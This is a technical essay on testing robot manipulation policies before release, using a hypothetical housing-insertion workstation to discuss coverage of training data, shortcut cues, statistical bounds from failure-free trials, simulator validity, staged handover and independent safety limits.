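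In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that recordings of people improved a robot policy only once its robot pretraining was large and diverse enough. Their four test scenarios appeared in the human recordings but not in the robot ones. The result supports counting some human recordings towards coverage for a broadly pretrained policy, but it doesn't show that the policy could do without any recordings of those scenarios.

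The opposing view is that a policy won't necessarily work in a new combination of conditions just because each condition is familiar. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Teach and Grow* that combinations of physical conditions multiply, so covering object position and clutter separately does not cover the two together. They make this argument while proposing an alternative to retraining and don't test it on its own.

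*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In many benchmark tasks, each object tends to appear in the same location, which encourages the same kind of shortcut as the blue bench at site B. When the researchers broke such links, models that had done well before succeeded far less often. Tests on held-out combinations also exposed the problem, even when objects moved very little. Counting how often each object appears in each location would reveal such gaps before training.

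A policy can fail even when every declared combination of conditions appears in the training data. Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) that the usual tests of new lighting, clutter and objects mostly measure interpolation. They instead make the task itself progressively harder. Policies that had appeared to generalise to changes such as distracting objects failed these harder tests.

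At the workstation, such a test might use a policy trained to fill one or two fixtures in a row and have it fill six. The table would show no gap, because each housing, position, light level and force would fall in a covered cell and the number of fixtures isn't one of the table's parameters. The result matters less for a station that only fills one fixture, but it is still a reason not to treat success with new lighting as proof that a policy has learned the general procedure.

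*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues that nobody has independently verified that a model's understanding of images and language is enough to support physical decisions, and that current evaluations cannot test this. Success in unfamiliar homes is still evidence of how a policy performs in those homes, whatever explains it. But a model's ability to name an oily housing does not show that it can press one safely.

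Much of the disagreement comes down to whether conditions interact. Suppose the workstation policy succeeds in 95% of dry insertions in good light, 90% with oil and 90% in dim light. If the two effects are independent, success with both should be about:

0.90 × 0.90 / 0.95 = 85%

But if the policy uses the camera image to correct a slipping part, dim light may remove the information it needs, and the success rate could be much lower. A short trial wouldn't settle the question, because even if 17 of 20 runs succeeded, matching the prediction, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

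*An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (2026) introduces MESA, a benchmark that separately tests new layouts, object instances, object categories and combinations of subtasks. Such tests can help a team decide which kinds of empty cell its policy is likely to handle. For ordinary cells, if the policy consistently succeeds on many combinations missing from the archive, the team would have a fair reason to leave some others unrecorded.

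The same reasoning is unsafe for critical cells, because an overall success rate, like coverage weighted by expected use, can be very high even if the policy fails in every one of them.

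## Which gaps can the comparison not reveal?

An archive that fills every critical cell can still have gaps that its coverage table doesn't show, because the table contains only the parameters somebody declared, the values somebody recorded, and the episodes the team can open.

### A parameter missing from the declaration

Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that falls inside the domain only because the domain's description lacks a parameter. Their take-off example describes the domain by altitude and Mach number but leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model then receives an input that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. In their example, a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet gets the response for Mach 0.225 at the same height. The effect is real, but these figures are only illustrative,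 because temperature alone would have to rise by 78% on the absolute scale to cause a difference that large.

Something similar could happen at the housing workstation. Suppose the housings are made of a plastic that softens as it absorbs moisture from the air, and operators recorded all 600 episodes in one humid week. That week, a thin housing had a stiffness of 10 N/mm, so pressing it 2 mm past first contact took 20 N. In dry winter air the stiffness is 14 N/mm, and the same movement produces 28 N, above the 25 N limit for thin housings. The housing type, position, light and surface match the recordings, so the table shows no gap.

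Runtime monitoring may not help either. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if developers could detect novelty in operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. They suggest checking whether the output leaves its permitted range, and a 25 N force limit would stop this press. But a housing that had softened to 5 N/mm would take only 10 N, which is within the declared range, and might be left loose in the fixture.

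The best remedy is to look for missing parameters before recording. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 supplies a starting list of factors and recommends exploratory methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), where engineers don't understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings. In STPA, engineers take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. For "press 2 mm past contact", they would ask what could make 2 mm too far. One answer is stiffness, which can depend on moisture, temperature and the age of the part.

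This still depends on what the engineers know about plastics. If the recorded force at a given depth varies much more between sessions than within them, that suggests an unlisted cause. Operators would have to record in different seasons to see this variation, and the team should log temperature and humidity even if neither is in the declaration.

If the team later added humidity as a parameter with three ranges, the workstation would have 768 possible cells instead of 256. All 600 episodes would fall in the most humid range, so cell coverage would drop from 50% to 17% without any change to the archive.

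### Variation inside a filled cell

The workstation's declaration defines part position only by distance from the nominal spot, so the comparison cannot reveal missing directions. A housing 17 mm to the left and one 17 mm to the right belong to the same cell, so the cell can be full even if every recorded housing was on the left. The ring from 15 to 20 mm also has seven times the area of the circle from 0 to 5 mm, so the same number of episodes covers it one-seventh as densely.

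Stefani and colleagues warn that ranges that are too wide can conceal safety-critical gaps. Merging parameters can have the same effect, such as by combining the type and intensity of rain or snow into one "precipitation" value. They suggest temporarily refining the merged ranges to check whether new safety-critical behaviour appears. The workstation team could do something similar on paper by splitting each position ring into four directions and recounting. If one direction has no data, the declaration should include direction as a parameter.

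A coverage table with a finer grid still doesn't describe how the policy represents its inputs internally. Stefani and colleagues note that a neural network may represent two meaningfully different inputs almost identically, or two similar inputs very differently. Recordings spread evenly over the bench may therefore be spread unevenly in the policy's internal representation.

### Conflicting or poor demonstrations

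A count treats every episode alike, so it cannot reveal when episodes conflict. Suppose a post stands between the parts tray and the fixture, and one cell of the table shows 20 good episodes. In ten of them the operator carries the housing 40 mm to the left of the post, and in the other ten 40 mm to the right. A policy that predicts a single path and is trained to minimise squared error will learn the average, which runs straight into the post. Diffusion policies can represent both routes and pick one, so the harm depends on the type of model.

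Poor demonstrations can also be labeled as successful. An operator who sees a housing seat properly will mark the episode as a success, even if an inspector finds a hairline crack the next day. The policy then learns the pressing motion that caused the crack.

To find these problems, the team needs to store the operator's identity and the part's inspection result with each episode. It can then plot each operator's paths and forces separately in each critical cell and watch the episodes that stand out. Some of these will show useful recoveries, so a person should decide which to remove.

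### A misleading cue

When every oily housing came from site B, with its blue bench, the team could discover the link because it had recorded the site. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* measures such links with normalised mutual information:

link = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here u is a property that matters for the task, such as oil, and v is one that doesn't, such as the site. H measures how varied each property is, and I measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The result is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. In the workstation's archive, it is 1 for surface and site. Adding 20 dry episodes at site B and 20 oily ones at site A would lower it only to 0.61, so the team would probably need more than these 40 episodes to weaken the cue much.

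Even an exact measure of the link cannot predict whether a policy will follow the cue. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained a physical robot to place a cup on a left or right target according to a written instruction. In the training data, purple cups always went left and green cups always went right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The group then tested crossed cases, such as an instruction to put the purple cup on the right:

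| Cue in training | Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed | Followed the cue, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two models learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task and differ only in the vision-language model they build on. With the towel, both scored 100% under the usual pairing, but SmolVLA-V1 ignored the instruction in every crossed trial. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model had only one training run per condition, but the difference between 27.5% and 100% is large.

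A pair count would have shown that the combination of purple cup and right target was missing, but only if the team had declared cup colour as a parameter. It would probably miss gaps involving a towel in the background, because few teams would think to declare one.

More variety can also make a cue stronger. In a simulated experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, the number of camera viewpoints rose from two to ten, but each task had its own viewpoint. Success in crossed cases fell to zero even though coverage of viewpoints improved. On a physical arm, adding "bridge" recordings of a third object from both of the original viewpoints raised success in crossed cases from 20% to 75%.

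If the team suspects a particular cue and the policy takes instructions, it can check for the cue without moving the robot. Gerigk and colleagues take stored images from one task, pair them with the instruction for the other, and compare the policy's internal signals with those it produces for each task normally:

action margin = (distance to instructed task − distance to cued task) / distance between the two tasks

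A positive margin means that the policy's signals are closer to the task suggested by the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint in simulation, a higher margin was associated with more cue-following (rank correlation 0.83). But someone has to guess the cue before the margin can be measured, and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* could not identify the specific cues that policies pick up from large mixed archives.

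Gerigk and colleagues also made visual features a less stable guide to the task during training. Both models then succeeded in more than 90% of crossed trials with the towel. The method was less dependable in simulation, where π0.5 still followed the cue about 90% of the time after one of three training runs, so a team that uses it should still test crossed cases.

### Why visiting a cell is not enough

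Running faulty code does not necessarily expose the fault. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by Voas in which a test exposes a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the fault makes the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state affects an output that someone can observe. They note that covering a cell with a test meets only the first condition.

Suppose glare makes the workstation policy misjudge the tilt of a housing. A trial under a bright lamp meets the first condition. The second requires the glare to fall on the part of the image that the policy uses to judge tilt. The third requires the error to change the result. If the fixture's sloped rim guides a housing tilted by 1° into place, the trial counts as a success, and the fault may stay hidden until the rim wears down.

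A filled cell in the training archive meets none of the three conditions, because an operator was controlling the arm. In automated driving, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that 100% coverage by some criterion still leaves the probability of a crash per mile unknown.

Stefani and colleagues propose adding fault injection or mutation analysis, in which engineers introduce faults to see whether the tests detect them. They have not yet tried this with their method. The workstation team could shift the camera image enough to cause a 1° error in tilt, then repeat the trials. If every trial still succeeds, the same trials would also fail to detect a real fault of that size. The team could then record the sideways force at the wrist as well as success or failure.

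### Conditions that nobody has recorded yet

A team may also want to know how often the robot will meet a combination that is missing from the archive. The Good–Turing method, already mentioned as the basis of *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimates this from the cells that contain only one episode. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the estimate as:

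unseen share = number of cells with exactly one episode / total number of episodes

If 18 of the 600 episodes are alone in their cells, the estimated chance that a new episode falls in an unseen cell is 18/600, or 3%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) offers an intuitive explanation. If you remove each episode in turn and compare it with the other 599, you find no other episode in its cell 18 times out of 600. A new episode should fall in an unseen cell about as often.

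Half of the workstation's possible cells are empty, but only about 3% of future episodes from the same source would fall in one of them, because operators who keep working in the same way rarely produce the missing combinations.

The estimate is also imprecise at this sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of episodes. For 600 episodes, the typical error could be up to 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than the estimate itself. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 20% less squared error than Good–Turing, but that reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

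More seriously, the method assumes that episodes are independent. If the operators repeat every arrangement at least once before changing it, no cell contains exactly one episode, and the estimate is 0% however many conditions are missing. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when neighbouring samples depend strongly on each other, the error may persist even with unlimited data, and it develops an estimator for such sequences. A simpler precaution is to count each arrangement once per session.

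The method also assumes that future episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones. The archive has no oily parts in the dimmest light. If the factory presses all its oily housings, 5% of the total, on a night shift in that light, then at least 5% of its work falls in unseen cells, rather than the estimated 3%.

If the team knows how the proportions differ, it can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this when estimating the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed. It weights each observation by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test sample. In one experiment, the resulting upper limit held in 98% of runs, against a target of 95%, but the method required roughly 100 to 200 extra samples.

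Suppose 12 of the workstation's 18 lone episodes show oily parts, which make up 25% of the archive but 5% of the expected work. Each of these gets a weight of 5/25, or 0.2, and each of the six dry ones gets 95/75, or about 1.27. If the proportions are otherwise the same, the estimate is:

(12 × 0.2 + 6 × 1.27) / 600 = 1.7%

The correction would still miss the night shift, because operators never record oily parts in the dimmest light, so those cells have no lone episodes to weight. It is more reliable to compare the archive with the factory's job log, as in set-difference coverage but counting jobs instead of combinations. If 30 of 600 randomly chosen jobs fall in cells missing from the archive, the unseen share of jobs is about 5%.

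### Training data that the buyer cannot open

When a team fine-tunes a purchased model without access to its original training recordings, the seller's training can change how the policy uses the buyer's data. In a simulated task, Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of SmolVLA on the same 400 episodes. The first had already been trained on robot actions, while the second started with random values in the part that produces actions. With the usual pairing of background and target, the first succeeded in 98% of trials and the second in 95%. When a background appeared with a different target, the first version never followed the background, while the second always did.

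An audit of the 400 episodes would have given the same result for both. The earlier training did not solve the problem either, since the first version completed only 5% of the crossed trials.

If the seller doesn't disclose its data, the buyer can't tell whether the data includes oily parts, how many sites it came from, or whether it contains poor demonstrations. The buyer also can't tell why the policy succeeds in a condition missing from the buyer's own archive. If the policy handles an oily housing, for example, it may have generalised, or the seller's data may have included thousands of similar parts. Only generalisation would be a reason for optimism about other conditions the archive lacks.

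The buyer could send its declaration to the seller and ask how many recordings fall in each cell, which wouldn't require the seller to release any of them. This only works for properties that the seller has labelled. Otherwise, the buyer should assume that the earlier data adds no recordings to critical cells. It should also ask for the base model's version number, since an updated model may behave differently after fine-tuning on the same archive.

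### A comparison that has gone out of date

The archive stays the same while the robot changes. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose slowly degrading actuators make a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate. The inputs may look the same as before, but the right response to them has changed. Several ordinary changes could do this at the workstation:

- **Wear.** With a grip force of 30 N and a friction coefficient of 0.7, two new finger pads can hold a housing against a press of up to 42 N. If wear reduces the coefficient to 0.4, the housing slips at 24 N, so the policy can no longer make any of the presses in the 25–40 N cells.
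- **A moved camera.** If a knock turns a camera by 1°, a part 600 mm away appears to move by about 10 mm. Recalibration corrects the software that measures part position, but a policy that uses the raw images still reacts as though the part had moved.
- **A new gripper.** If its fingers are 15 mm longer, the wrist has to stay 15 mm farther back to put the fingertips in the same place. The recorded joint angles then no longer match the tool poses the job requires.

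The coverage table stays the same in all three cases. The team should therefore store the gripper model, the age of the pads, and the camera and sensor calibrations with each recording session, so that it can see when a new comparison is due. It can detect gradual changes by having a conventional program repeat the same few insertions every week. If the forces or positions drift beyond a preset limit, the team should repair the robot or repeat the comparison.

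### Which gaps a team can expect to find

| Does the comparison find it? | Gap | Example at the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, if the labels are accurate | Missing value, pair or cell | No oily parts in the dimmest light |
| Reliably, if the labels are accurate | Too few separate sessions | All oily episodes from one day |
| Only if someone recorded the quantity | Unmeasured force | No wrist sensor during recording |
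| Only if someone recorded the quantity | Missing parameter | Humidity |
| Only if someone recorded the quantity | Variation within a cell | All housings to the left of the nominal spot |
| Only if someone recorded the quantity | Change in hardware | Worn finger pads |
| No | Cue that the policy actually follows | Slow pressing at a blue bench |
| No | State that the policy's own mistakes produce | Housing tilted by a late grasp |
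| No | Contents of undisclosed training data | Oily parts in the seller's archive |

A team can shrink the middle group by logging more, and can usually start with inexpensive instruments such as a humidity sensor. Better logging doesn't help with the last group. The seller can supply the missing counts for its own data, but the team has to run the policy to learn which cues it follows and which mistakes it makes.

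## What else must be shown before the policy is given control?

The housing workstation has 32 critical cells, each combining an oily part with a force of 25–40 N, and its archive covers only six of them. The team has to decide what to do about the other 26. They then have to test the trained policy, because even a complete set of recordings doesn't show how the policy behaves.

### Four ways to deal with a gap

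The team can record the missing conditions, remove them from the policy's domain, prevent them physically, or refuse to release the policy.

At ten episodes per cell, filling the 26 empty cells takes 260 recordings, and the other six cells may need more. Operators should spread the work over several days and both sites, so that the oily parts aren't all recorded at one bench. They also need a screen around the fixture, because an oily part can fly out under load even when a person is steering the arm.

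Narrowing the domain is quicker, but it can't remove only these cells. The peak force of an insertion is unknown until it happens, so the component around the policy cannot reject only the oily parts that will need more than 25 N. If it can detect oil, it can reject every oily part, but that removes 128 cells from the policy's domain to exclude 32 and leaves people to do about 100 of the line's 2,000 daily insertions.

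A physical change can remove the condition or limit the harm. Washing the parts first would keep oil off the fixture, provided someone checks that each batch is clean. Limiting the arm to 25 N would prevent the high forces, but the arm could no longer seat dry housings that need 35 N. A closed guard keeps parts from hitting anyone, but the policy is just as likely to lose them.

Yang and colleagues give a screening formula that helps to compare such responses:

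risk = exposure × chance of the event × (1 − chance of avoiding harm) × severity

Suppose the station makes ten critical insertions a day with someone standing in front of it, the policy loses 2% of those parts, and the person avoids half of the lost parts. A part would hit someone about every ten days. Washing the oil off 90% of oily parts would lower exposure and lengthen that interval to about 100 days. Retraining on new recordings might lower the 2% loss rate, but only trials of the retrained policy can show by how much.

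The team should refuse to release the policy if the station cannot detect oil, nobody can wash the parts, there is no room for a guard, and the recordings don't exist. It should agree on this rule early, because the pressure to release is greatest once the robot is installed and everything else works.

### How many failure-free trials are enough?

Testers should count task failures and unsafe actions separately during trials. Leaving a housing crooked in the fixture is a task failure, but making one fly out is an unsafe action.

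If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on a policy's failure rate after a series of trials without failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates this bound as 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50.

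Trials from one session are rarely independent, so the earlier correction for correlated trials applies here too. It cuts Yang and colleagues' 300 runs in 15 sessions to about 103 effective trials, but only on their assumption that the correlation within a session is 0.1. If none of the runs fails, the team cannot estimate the correlation from them, because every outcome is the same, and the bound depends heavily on the assumption:

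| Assumed correlation | Effective trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

More sessions with fewer trials in each would make the result less dependent on a guess.

To show a failure rate below 5% in one cell, the team needs about 60 independent trials without a failure. Doing this in all 256 cells takes 15,360 trials. At two minutes each, including resetting the fixture, that is 512 hours, or 64 eight-hour shifts. Testing only the 32 critical cells takes 1,920 trials, or eight shifts.

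A rule that allows no failures will also reject good policies. A policy that fails in only 0.1% of trials has a 15% chance of completing all 1,920 without a failure. If the team instead runs 93 trials per cell and allows one failure in each cell, the bound is still 5%, and the same policy has an 88% chance of passing every cell. This takes 2,976 trials in total, and the team has to choose the rule before testing starts.

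Even a 5% bound is weak evidence of safety. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would still make 100 mistakes a day if it acted as intended 99% of the time. At the workstation, with ten critical insertions a day, a 5% failure rate would mean losing a part about every two days. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failure-free trials in each cell. Yang and colleagues accept that physical testing alone may not establish very low failure rates, and say that engineering analysis has to supply some of the evidence. For the oily housings, a calculation showing that the guard can stop a flying part is more convincing than any number of trials the team could practically run.

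### A release gate for each cell

Yang and colleagues propose a release gate with three conditions, all of which must hold in every critical cell:

- The lower confidence bound on the success rate is at or above a threshold.
- The upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe actions is at or below a threshold.
- In 99% of control cycles, the time from sensing to movement is within a deadline.

The thresholds come from the risk analysis, and the team sets them before it compares any models.

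They illustrate the gate with two hypothetical models for a warehouse robot, each tested in 1,000 trials with people present:

| | Model A | Model B | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 94% | 91% | Set for each cell |
| Unsafe actions | 12 | 2 | None on the raw count |
| Upper bound on unsafe rate | 1.91% | 0.60% | At most 1% |
| 99th-percentile loop time | 180 ms | 60 ms | At most 100 ms |

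Model A succeeds more often but fails the safety and timing conditions. Model B meets both, but it cannot be released until its success rate also passes in each critical cell.

The bounds come from the Wilson formula:

upper bound = (p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With 60 failure-free trials, this formula gives 4.3%, while the exact calculation above gives 4.9%, so the team should also choose its formula in advance.

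Pooling trials can hide a serious problem in one cell. If both of Model B's unsafe actions happened in the 50 trials with oily parts, the upper bound for that cell would be 11%, and the model would fail. The timing condition uses a 99th percentile, so it doesn't limit how long the slowest 1% of cycles take. If safety depends on meeting every deadline, an independent controller has to take over whenever the policy is late.

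Choosing between two policies on success rate also takes more trials than most teams run. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. The survey describes a sequential test that checks results as they come in and can stop early, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

### Searching for likely failures

Because thorough testing takes so long, it makes sense to look for the worst conditions first. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this with edited images. The method takes images from normal episodes and uses an image generator to change one thing, such as the lighting or the height of the table. It then measures how far the policy's internal signals for each edited image are from its signals for normal images. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images whose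 distance exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the method gives the right failure rate for normal conditions.

The group tested two grasping policies on a real arm in 12 altered conditions, with at least 20 trials per policy in each. Predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. These predictions are too imprecise for deciding whether to release a policy but good enough for deciding which conditions to test first.

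Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. This result would have been hard to guess. The training set had more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied object positions, but the positions varied across the table, not in height.

The group then recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where predicted performance was worst. Success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and backgrounds for which the group had recorded no new demonstrations.

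The method can only find problems that show up in a picture. Majumdar and colleagues note that it would miss a change in an object's mass, and it would miss a thin film of oil for the same reason. The generator can also change only the conditions that somebody has thought of, such as table height.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce that dependence on guesswork. The method runs the policy under known variations and labels each run as a success or failure. A model learns to place conditions with similar outcomes close together, and a second program, trained by trial and error, searches this map for places where failure is likely. The method can therefore rank untested conditions by how likely the policy is to fail. The paper reports finding up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models did.

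In four simulated tasks, the program's accuracy on 21 variations it had not seen ranged from 61% to 80%. It will therefore miss some failures, so a low ranking from the search does not show that a condition is safe.

The search was more useful for choosing training data. A simulated lifting policy's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8% after fine-tuning on 1.3 GB of data from the failures that the search ranked highest. Fine-tuning on all known failures took 9.0 GB and raised accuracy only to 85.5%. According to Sagar and colleagues' conference slides, the better result came from fine-tuning on the top three failures, while another set of three raised accuracy only to 75.4%.

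### Testing in simulators and world models

Simulated trials would remove much of the cost, if their results matched reality. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, and *X2Real* (2026) use simulators that calculate motion from physics. *RoboWorld* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) use learned world models, which predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. All five compare their results with those from physical robots:

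| Source | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | 22 pairings of a robot and a task | 0.97 |
| *X2Real* | Success in general manipulation | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | Success in all tasks, including precise ones | 0.74 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies on a public leaderboard | 0.99 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies of varied design, with 20 real trials each | 0.88 |
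| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy under changed backgrounds, distractors and objects | 0.86 |

These high correlations mostly show that a simulator ranks policies or conditions correctly. If every simulated success rate were 20 points too low, the correlation would still be perfect. The Veo simulator's success rates are in fact lower than the real ones. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, simulated scores differ from real ones by between −0.110 and +0.080, which is close enough to compare policies but too coarse to confirm that a policy fails no more than 5% of the time.

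Overestimating a policy's success is more dangerous than underestimating it. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier world models tend to show a completed task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's new model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the researchers measured this against another simulator, not a real robot.

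Simulators are weak at modelling contact and friction, which matters most for the critical cells. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists liquids as another weak point, and an oily press involves all three. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, the typical torque error over a recorded movement was 0.7 to 4.0 newton-metres, depending on the joint. Half a metre from the joint, an error of 4 newton-metres corresponds to 8 N, so a 20 N press could be mistaken for one above the 25 N limit for thin housings.

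A policy that uses force readings cannot run in a simulator that produces only images. *HapticWorld* (2026) addresses this with a world model that also predicts torque, and the model ranked policies in the same order as real trials on three tasks. *Physical Canvas* (2026) combines vision and touch. Adding state information to its training raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89.

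The workstation team could run thousands of simulated insertions to find the worst cells, then test those on the robot. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between simulated and real success, including for the weakest condition. Simulated trials should not count towards the 60 that a cell needs, because running more of them does not correct a wrong friction value.

Simulation is most useful for scenes too dangerous to set up. The Veo team generated images with hazards and ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pick up a bottle when one of several was unsafe to handle. The team found unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples of it on a physical robot.

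### Handing over control in stages

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a shadow evaluation, in which the policy receives sensor data but its commands don't reach the motors. At the workstation, the team could replay stored episodes and check the commands for wrong units, sudden jumps, forbidden joint angles and late responses. Replay cannot show what would happen after a mistake, because each stored image is the result of the operator's action, not the policy's, so a policy that drifts 2 mm to the left at every step could look fine.

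The team next runs the arm at reduced speed and force. At a quarter of the speed, the arm has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy. But with a 15 N force cap, it cannot finish any insertion in the upper two force ranges, so this stage provides no evidence about the critical cells. The arm also moves more slowly than in the recordings, and the policy may behave differently at the recorded speed. The team therefore has to raise the limits in steps and repeat the trials at each step.

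In supervised trials at full speed and force, an operator stands outside the guard with a stop button. Each time the operator steps in, nobody learns what the policy would have done. For n trials with k known failures and m unresolved interventions, Yang and colleagues report a range:

k/n to (k + m)/n

With 500 trials, no known failures and 12 interventions, the observed failure rate is between 0% and 2.4%, because an intervention can't be counted as a success even if it is described as precautionary. If all 12 would have been failures, the upper bound on the true rate is 3.9%.

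Wider use should begin at one station with an easy mix of parts, after the team has set thresholds for expanding or returning to the previous system. Averages can mislead here too. In one example, three sites with success rates of 88%, 86% and 72% average 82%, which hides the poor result at the third site. In another, the success rate in every cell stays the same, but overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.3% because more of the work moves to a difficult cell. At the workstation, a delivery of oily housings could lower overall success in the same way overnight.

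### What monitors and independent limits add

Some failures will occur after release, and a runtime monitor can catch some of them early. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that need no examples of failure. One checks whether successive plans agree, since a policy that predicts actions in batches plans for the same moment more than once. Another uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot is moving smoothly but making no progress.

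A team can set the alarm threshold so that, for example, at most 5% of normal episodes raise a false alarm. Yang and colleagues warn that such a threshold does not limit the rate of unsafe behaviour. A monitor could meet the 5% target and still miss every housing that slips.

Monitoring should cover loop time as well as success. In a hypothetical case from the same survey, a camera update leaves success at 96% but raises the 99th-percentile loop time from 72 to 128 ms, past a 100 ms deadline. The robot should then restrict its motion, and the team should restore the previous version without waiting for a collision.

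Independent limits work even if the policy is wrong. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any forbidden command with the closest permitted one. For people near the robot, a separate system has to keep a minimum distance:

distance = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + vᵣ²/2a + allowance

Here vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, Tᵣ is the reaction time, Tₛ is the stopping time, and a is the robot's deceleration. The allowance covers a person's reach and errors in measuring position. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², Yang and colleagues calculate a required distance of 1.90 m. If weaker brakes reduce the deceleration to 1.2 m/s², the reaction takes 60 ms longer and the sensors become 10 cm less precise, the required distance rises to 2.86 m. A system that still used 1.90 m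 would treat a person 2 m away as safe.

The limits should not depend on the computer that runs the policy. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced a robot safety platform whose safety processor has its own power, clock and connections. The platform can also use cameras mounted around the worksite to watch for people. This description comes from NVIDIA, and a buyer would still have to show that the limits suit its robot and building.

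None of this gives the policy the examples it lacks. If the team limits the force to 25 N whenever a sensor detects oil, the arm will stop partway through about ten insertions a day, and the policy will be no better at finishing them. The filter enforces only the limits that somebody wrote into it, so it will not prevent a part from slipping at 20 N.

Stopping can create a hazard. An arm that presses a springy housing with 25 N stores energy in it, and opening the gripper at that moment could launch the part. The station needs a fallback that holds the housing and lowers the force slowly, and that fallback needs its own trials with oily parts.

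The team can use the stops to decide what to record next. Agia also describes a method for tracing a policy's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. If the stops at the fixture trace to a few fast presses of dry housings, operators can review those episodes and record slower presses of oily housings before the team retrains the policy and tests it again.
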